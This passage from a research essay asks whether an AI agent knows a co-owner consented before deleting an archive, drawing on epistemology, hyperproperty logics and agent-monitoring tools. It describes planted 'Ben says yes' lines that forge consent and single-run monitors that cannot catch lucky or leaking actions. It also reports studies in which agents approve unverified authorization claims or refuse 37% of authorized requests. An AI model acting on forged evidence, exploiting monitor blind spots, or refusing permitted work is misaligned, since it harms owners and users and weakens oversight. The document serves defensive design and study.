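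The wording of the evidence also affects whether a model approves an action. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) gave models a risky action and a note that read "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized". Qwen2.5-14B approved 9% of the actions with this note and 98% with a plain statement that the action was authorized. Several other models, most of them small, approved nearly everything even with the warning. An instruction to reject unverified claims helped some models, but others ignored it or began to refuse legitimate requests.

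Models also fail to act when they have permission. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of requests that differ in one fact, such as whether the software had verified a memo's author, so that the agent should act on one request and refuse the other. Given labels for each source and a list of what the user was allowed to do, ten models got both requests right in 49% of pairs. They still failed to carry out 37% of the authorized requests, most often on the grounds that the material was sensitive. Sensitivity is a good reason to check permission, but these agents had already been shown that the user had it.

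### If 99% of users agree

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An agent could infer a 97% chance that its user would approve an action, and skip the prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes earlier work that does something similar, saving users effort by predicting their choices or reusing an old decision. It notes that in a simulated test of one such system, Janus, a rule that suited one case might not suit a later one.

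Even a perfect prediction that someone would consent if asked doesn't show that they have consented. If 99% of co-owners agree to a cleanup when asked, Ben would probably agree too. But if nobody has asked him, he hasn't communicated anything, and if he has never heard of the plan, he hasn't formed any intention about it. On either of the main views of consent, then, the probability that he has consented is close to zero.

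The case is harder when the statistic concerns real acts. Suppose 99 of 100 co-owners have signed a consent form, and the assistant can't see which ones. The probability of consent is then 0.99 for each archive. A yes over the channel where forgeries appear in 3.8% of refusals also gives a probability of 0.99, so a 99% threshold treats the two cases alike.

The two cases differ in what happens to someone who refuses. With the forgeable channel, a co-owner who refuses keeps the archive 96.2% of the time. With the statistic, the assistant deletes all 100 archives, and the one person who didn't sign had no way to stop it because the 0.99 came entirely from other people. A limit on the probability of deletion when consent is absent separates the two cases, since that probability is 3.8% in the first and 100% in the second.

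### Should anyone act on less than knowledge?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about action in general. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argue in *Knowledge and Action* (2008) that you should treat something as a reason for acting only if you know it. In one of their examples, you hold a ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. Someone offers you a cent for it, and you reason that you should sell because you will lose. This reasoning is absurd even though its premise is 99.99% likely to be true, and they explain the absurdity by the fact that you don't know you will lose.

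On the rival view, which Hawthorne and Stanley call the standard picture, rational people maximize expected value and knowledge plays no special part. This view also explains why you should keep the ticket, since its expected value is 50 cents. Hawthorne and Stanley therefore add a case in which selling has the higher expected value. If someone offers five dollars for a ticket worth two on average, you should sell, but "I will lose" is still a bad reason to sell.

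Their examples of conditional orders are closer to the archive case, because they have the same form as "Delete the archive if Ben consents." In one, a head chef tells an assistant chef to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. If the assistant takes it out without knowing whether it is done, they have made a mistake, even if the cake turns out to be perfect.

Other critics think that a justified belief is enough to act on, even if it turns out to be false. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that someone with good reason to think they know may have an excuse, but has still broken the norm. They also describe a woman whose husband goes missing in a war and who, after five years, reasonably assumes he is dead and remarries, only for him to come home. They think he can fairly complain that she remarried without knowing, and that her justified belief doesn't even excuse her. This example is less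 decisive than the cake example, because his complaint might just be that he was alive. It shows that knowledge is what matters only if she would have done something wrong even if he had died.

Another objection, from Stephen Schiffer, is that if you come to a fork in the road and think the restaurant is probably on the left, it is rational to turn left without knowing that it is there. Hawthorne and Stanley answer that you can act on your knowledge that the restaurant is more likely to be on the left. By the same reasoning, an assistant that knows consent is 99.7% likely may treat that likelihood as a reason, so their principle doesn't rule out thresholds by itself. It does rule out reasoning from "Ben consents" when the assistant knows only that he probably does, and a rule that permits deletion only if Ben consents requires that premise.

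Everyday judgments may also be an uncertain guide for software. Hawthorne and Stanley point out that in ordinary life people rarely get evidence that makes something almost certain without also giving them knowledge of it. An agent that calculates the probability of consent from a forgery rate and a prior can routinely be almost certain without knowing.

Their own view has a problem with high stakes. They assign probability 1 to whatever a person knows, which seems to imply that you should bet any amount on what you know. One of their two replies is that knowledge depends on the stakes, so you can know something when the stakes are low and stop knowing it when they rise. A designer gets a similar effect by including more runs in the system for a permanent deletion than for a reversible one.

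The other reply is that someone who bets everything on what they know may act correctly and still reveal a dangerous disposition, because they would make the same bet if they were wrong but everything looked the same to them. Moses's proof uses the same comparison, between the genuine run and a forged run that looks the same to the assistant.

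## Can a monitor tell from a log that the agent knew?

Suppose an auditor later checks the log of Ana's assistant. It has three entries: the assistant opened the notes file, the file contained "Ben says yes", and the assistant deleted the archive. Suppose also that Ben did consent.

Suppose Ana writes only what is true, and Ben has promised not to withdraw his consent before the cleanup. The assistant knew that Ben consented if only Ana could edit the notes file, but not if anyone with a link could. The log is the same in both cases, so a program that receives only the log will be wrong about one of them.

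More detail about the run may not help. Suppose that anyone can edit the file, but the auditor has a reliable edit history showing that Ana wrote the line. The auditor now knows that Ben consented. But the assistant never looked at the edit history, so it didn't know that Ben had consented when it deleted the archive. To judge the assistant, the auditor has to find out who else could have written the line.

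### The knowledge rule as a condition on two runs

In their 2010 paper "Hyperproperties", Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider developed a general theory of requirements that, like the knowledge rule, apply to sets of runs. A limit on a service's average response time is a simple example, because one slow run doesn't show that the average is too high.

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which adds "for all runs" and "for some run" to ordinary temporal logic. Each fact in a formula carries the name of a run, so delete_π means that the assistant deletes the archive in run π. If local_π is the assistant's local state in that run, the knowledge rule can be written as

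∀π ∀π′ G((delete_π ∧ local_π = local_π′) → consent_π′).

If the assistant deletes at some step of one run, consent must be in force at that step of every run in which the assistant then has the same local state. The two runs can be the same run, and then the formula reduces to the plain rule.

Two finite runs are enough to prove a violation. One is the genuine run up to the deletion, and the other is the forged run up to the point where the assistant has read the planted line. The assistant doesn't have to delete anything in the forged run, and nothing that happens later in either run can repair the violation.

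A designer might also want the opposite guarantee, that the assistant deletes the archive once it knows that Ben consents. This is much harder to test. If the assistant waits, it follows the rule only if it doesn't know, which means the system has another run where the assistant's local state is the same but Ben hasn't consented. An auditor who has looked through a thousand runs without finding such a run can't conclude that none exists.

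Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) prove a general result of this kind in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*. It covers rules of the form "for every run there is another run such that F always holds between them". If F can fail when a run is compared with itself, and if every state of the first run has some conceivable partner that satisfies F, then no finite set of observed runs ever settles whether the system keeps the rule. "Act once you know" has a slightly more complicated form, but the same reasoning applies. A run that lacks a partner might get one later, and a new run without a partner might also appear.

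### Runs that are out of step

The HyperLTL formula compares step 3 of one run with step 3 of another, so it misses some violations if the assistant has no clock. Suppose the assistant reads the note at step 2 in both runs. In the genuine run, it deletes the archive at step 3. In the withdrawn run, Ben phones Ana at step 3 and the assistant deletes the archive at step 4. The assistant's context just before the deletion is the same in both runs. At step 3 of the withdrawn run, Ben's consent is still in force because the call has not ended, so a step-by-step comparison does not flag the deletion in the genuine run. Detecting the violation requires comparing step 3 of the genuine run with step 4 of the withdrawn run.

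One remedy is to let runs pause. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) adds idle steps to the model and marks them as idle, so a formula can line up two runs by pausing one of them. The formula then has to exclude runs that pause forever and pairs that don't line up correctly.

Comparing runs at different times can also make automatic checking impossible. Bombardelli, Bozzelli and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Asynchronous Logics for Hyperproperties*, report that for several logics of this kind, no program can decide in general whether a system satisfies a formula, even if the formula uses only "for all runs" quantifiers. They also identify a restricted logic for which a program can decide this. It covers everything one agent knows without a clock, which is enough for Ana's assistant. For several agents, it covers only the synchronized case, so it may not cover a rule that the sub-agent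 must know what the orchestrator knows.

These logics usually assume perfect recall, meaning that an agent remembers everything it has observed, so they compare whole histories of observations. If an assistant's software replaces old messages with summaries, comparing its current local states is more accurate.

### Are logics of runs and logics of knowledge the same?

HyperLTL can express the knowledge rule without the operator K, but some other requirements still need K. In *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014) proved that a temporal logic with K and HyperCTL\*, a more flexible relative of HyperLTL, can each express requirements that the other can't.

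Their example of something only the logic with K can express is that an agent will eventually know a fact. If the assistant receives no information, it will eventually know that Ben consents only if there is a single moment at which he consents in every run. A HyperCTL\* formula can compare only as many runs at a time as it has names for, but here the moment must be the same across any number of runs. The knowledge rule doesn't have this problem because it applies to every moment and every pair of runs, so checking the pairs one by one is enough.

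Conversely, HyperCTL\* can require two runs to differ at one moment and match at every later one. The logic with K can't express this, because it can't follow two particular runs together over time.

Clarkson and colleagues had proved that HyperLTL can express everything in linear temporal logic with K. Bozzelli and colleagues explain that the apparent contradiction comes from the earlier result's broader reading of the formulas, in which runs can carry extra true-or-false marks that the system doesn't control. A formula can use such a mark to pick out the moment when all runs have to agree. Bozzelli and colleagues also propose a logic that includes both approaches. It adds operators for the past and a quantifier over all runs at the same time step, so "the assistant knows that Ben consents" can be written as "Ben consents in every run where the assistant's observations so far have been the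 same". A program can check such formulas on finite systems, but the computation required grows extremely fast as the number of alternations between quantifiers increases.

### What can a monitor catch?

A monitor is a program that watches an agent's runs and reports violations. Most monitors judge each run separately. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on such monitors, using a scheduling assistant as the example. The assistant may reveal when its user is free, but the times it offers must not depend on why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting, and in another, the user has a confidential interview at the same time. If the assistant offers different times in the two runs, it leaks information, although each offer looks harmless by itself. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't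 detect any of these leaks.

The argument also applies to lucky deletions. If the genuine run were the only run in a system, the assistant would know that Ben consented, and flagging the deletion would be a false alarm. A monitor that judges single runs and never raises false alarms must therefore accept that run in every system. If it can see whether Ben consented, it can catch deletions without consent, but it can't catch an assistant that was right about his consent only by luck.

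Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge a leaking agent's actions one at a time, and the models approved almost all of them. When the same models saw the agent's two runs together, they flagged the leak. None of the six agent safeguards that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

Comparing runs takes more memory. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes monitors that receive a fixed number of runs in parallel from monitors that receive them one after another, with or without a limit on their number. Finkbeiner and colleagues credit Agrawal and Bonakdarpour with an earlier method for telling from a HyperLTL formula's form whether a monitor can check it. When the number of runs is unlimited, a monitor cannot check most formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists". For the other formulas, a simple monitor would store every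 run and compare each new one with all of them. Finkbeiner and colleagues reduce this work by discarding runs that add no new requirements and storing shared beginnings only once.

To check the knowledge rule, a monitor could keep a table with one row for each local state it has seen. In each row, the monitor records whether the assistant ever deleted an archive in that state and whether an owner's consent was ever missing in that state. If both are true for any state, the assistant has broken the rule, even if the two entries come from different months and the assistant never deleted anything without consent.

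Such a table would rarely produce a match for a language-model agent, because contexts contain dates, names and file numbers that differ from one run to the next. If the monitor ignored these details, it might treat two contexts as the same when the assistant could tell them apart. Finding no match also doesn't show that the assistant knew. A security tester can do better by trying to create the second run. If the tester plants the line without Ben's consent and gives the assistant the same context as in a real deletion, the two runs prove a violation.

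The monitor can also use a model of the system. Stucki and colleagues call this gray-box monitoring because the monitor has partial information about what else the system could do. They built a monitor for the privacy rule that a program should collect only the data it needs. It observes real runs and uses a program verifier to reason about the runs it hasn't observed. It can report a violation, report success or give no verdict.

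Such a monitor can sometimes tell from a single log that the assistant deleted something without knowing it had consent. After the genuine run, the monitor would search its model for a run in which the assistant has the same local state but no consent was given, and would find the forged one. If the model omits a way of forging the note, the monitor may clear an assistant that had consent but didn't know it, and if the model includes forgeries that can't happen, the monitor may raise false alarms.

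### Consent is usually missing from the log

So far, the monitor could see whether Ben consented, but real logs rarely record consent. Xiao and colleagues define the log that their software checks as the ordered sequence of the agent's tool calls, with each result attached to the call that produced it. Incoming messages don't add steps. Ben's phone call to Ana doesn't appear in such a log, so a monitor that reads only the log can't check even the plain rule.

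If the monitor counted the line "Ben says yes" as consent, it would be checking only the message rule. Entries from an approval service are better evidence, but they would not show a withdrawal made by phone.

Pandey and colleagues treat consent as something a monitor can check from a single run, as long as it receives the current state of consent. By consent, they mean the limits within which someone has agreed to share data. In their test, a live agent exceeded those limits in 22 of 60 runs by taking a series of steps that were each permitted. A guard that checked only whether each step fitted the user's task made no measurable difference, while one that also tracked how the steps combined prevented all of these failures. That guard worked because it had information about what had been agreed, so the same method wouldn't help a guard that had no more information about Ben than the assistant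 did.

An auditor could also phone a random sample of owners after the deletions and ask whether they had consented. If any had not, the assistant broke both the plain rule and the knowledge rule. If all had, the auditor can estimate how often the assistant deletes with consent, but the assistant could still have been lucky each time.

### Checking knowledge before deployment

A model checker is a program that examines every possible run of a system's model. Alpturer and colleagues used one called MCK, mentioned earlier, to test whether computers decide as soon as they know enough. They gave it a finite model of the agents and their environment, and a requirement about what the agents know and when. A monitor could not have settled whether the computers follow this "act once you know" rule from observed runs alone.

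When an agent's knowledge depends only on its current local state, the program's basic check is to list every state the system can reach and look for two in which the agent's local state is the same, with a deletion in one and no consent in the other. The program doesn't have to align the runs, because the runs definition compares moments wherever they occur.

No program could list every context a language model might have. But the designer can leave the model out by assuming that it may request a deletion at any time, and check only the gate that lets deletions through. Suppose the gate's local state consists of whether it holds an approval from Ben, and that an approval can arrive only while he consents. The possible states are then:

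| Does Ben consent? | Does the gate hold an approval? | Can this happen? |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | only if Ben can withdraw without the gate losing the approval |

If every withdrawal removes the approval in the same step, the last state, in which the gate holds an approval but Ben no longer consents, can't happen. A gate that opens only when it holds an approval then knows that Ben consents. If Ben can withdraw by phone, the program finds both of the last two states, and the gate can't tell them apart because it holds an approval in each. The designer can then change either the rules for withdrawal or the gate.

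Larger models are harder to check. Clarkson and colleagues' prototype checked systems of up to 10 states in about ten seconds or less but couldn't handle systems approaching 1,000 states. Alpturer and colleagues conclude that their approach is feasible at least for small models. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) adds quantifiers over runs to Alloy, a modeling language that could previously check temporal requirements only on individual runs.

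### Monitoring the evidence instead

A designer can combine the two methods by proving before deployment that some evidence E guarantees consent, and then monitoring only for E. This takes three steps:

1. Choose evidence that depends only on the local state of the component that carries out the deletion, such as an unused approval in the storage service's record.
2. Prove that Ben's consent is in force whenever E is present, in every run that satisfies a list of stated assumptions.
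3. Block every deletion that the component would carry out without E.

Together, these steps guarantee the knowledge rule. If the component deletes the archive, the third step ensures that E is present. The first step ensures that E is also present at every moment when the component's local state is the same. The second ensures that Ben consents at all of those moments, so the component knows that he does. The monitor in the third step checks an ordinary rule, G(delete → E), which it can check on a single run.

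The proof depends on the assumptions, so the designer should monitor them too where possible. A program can raise an alarm when a second person gains the right to edit Ana's notes or when someone registers a new key in Ben's name. It can't detect that someone else is holding Ben's phone. The log should also record the software version and access rights at the time of each deletion. If an auditor later finds that the notes file was open to everyone from March onward, the proof no longer covers deletions since March that relied on that file, even though their log entries look normal.

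In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) use a similar division of labor for agents that change their plans mid-task. They prove that an agent stays within its approved task if every effect passes through the check, the model covers the relevant effects, the evidence is current, and checking and acting form one indivisible step. While the agent runs, their software checks the evidence for each change of plan and again just before each effect.

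In one example, an agent may select unreviewed software and may send customers to the selected version, but it may not do both unless it records a review in between. The last action is the same with or without the review, so checking that action alone can't show whether the review was recorded. In 48 test cases where the agent had drifted from its task, the full system allowed no forbidden state, and it completed all 48 matching legitimate cases. A comparison program that checked only the sequence of actions stopped every forbidden sequence in the model, but let through 11 cases with other problems, such as outdated evidence.

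Zhu and Wang's proof covers only tasks with one person in charge. It doesn't cover the archive, where Ana and Ben are independent authorities and Ana's approval of the task doesn't include Ben's.

The second step can also fail when evidence enters the system. *FAVA* (2026) describes software that turns tasks and events into a graph of permissions and checks the graph again whenever it receives a new fact. Its formal guarantee covers only what happens after the evidence is in the graph. If the software enters "Ben consented" because of a planted line, the archive will still be deleted even if every later check is correct.

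### What can current tools express?

Most tools that enforce rules on agents use temporal logic. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls it the dominant language for specifying what these agents may do. A typical rule in the survey is that an agent may not access data unless it is authenticated. This rule works well because the software performs the authentication and records the result.

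Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and their coauthors presented in December 2025, checks such rules while the model is still writing a tool call. It reads the unfinished call, looks up any facts the rule mentions, and uses a logic solver to check whether adding the call to the log would break a rule. If so, the model has to try again. Kamath and colleagues report that compliance on customer-service tasks rose from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5. The 100% means the agents never broke the rules as written. For a rule about Ben, Agent-C would need a lookup that returns his current consent.

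Later tools can express more. *MENTOR* (2026) combines rules about the order of calls with limits on their arguments, and can require an agent to complete certain steps before it finishes. It uses a language model to label tool results written in ordinary language. In the archive example, that model would have to decide whether "Ben says yes" counts as consent from the same text the assistant had. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies a temporal logic with time limits and variables to recorded tool calls, along with checks of provenance. Such a logic can express a rule like "delete an archive only if an approval for that same archive arrived within the last minute".

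None of these tools have rules about what an agent knows. The gate that Shan and colleagues built comes close without using K, because it accounts for every possible value of an unresolved field, but it treats any definite value as correct.

*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) does use K. A language model proposes an action, and a separate program permits it only if a condition such as "agent a knows this fact" holds. However, the formal model covers only calls in which two agents exchange information, as in the gossip problems described earlier. Retrieving a document or sending an ordinary message would need further definitions. The main theorem, which relates the model to earlier work on gossip, doesn't extend to arbitrary tool calls or to rules with a probability threshold.

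The table compares what each tool would still need in order to enforce the archive rule:

| Tool | What its rules can refer to | What is missing for the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C | order of calls, results, lookups | a reliable record of Ben's current consent |
| *MENTOR* | order of calls, labeled results, arguments | a labeler that can't mistake a forgery for consent |
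| Zhu and Wang's software | sequences of effects, resources, versions | support for a second owner's authority |
| Shan and colleagues' gate | all values of unresolved fields | protection against a false value that looks settled |
| *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model* | what agents know | a model of tool calls such as "delete" |
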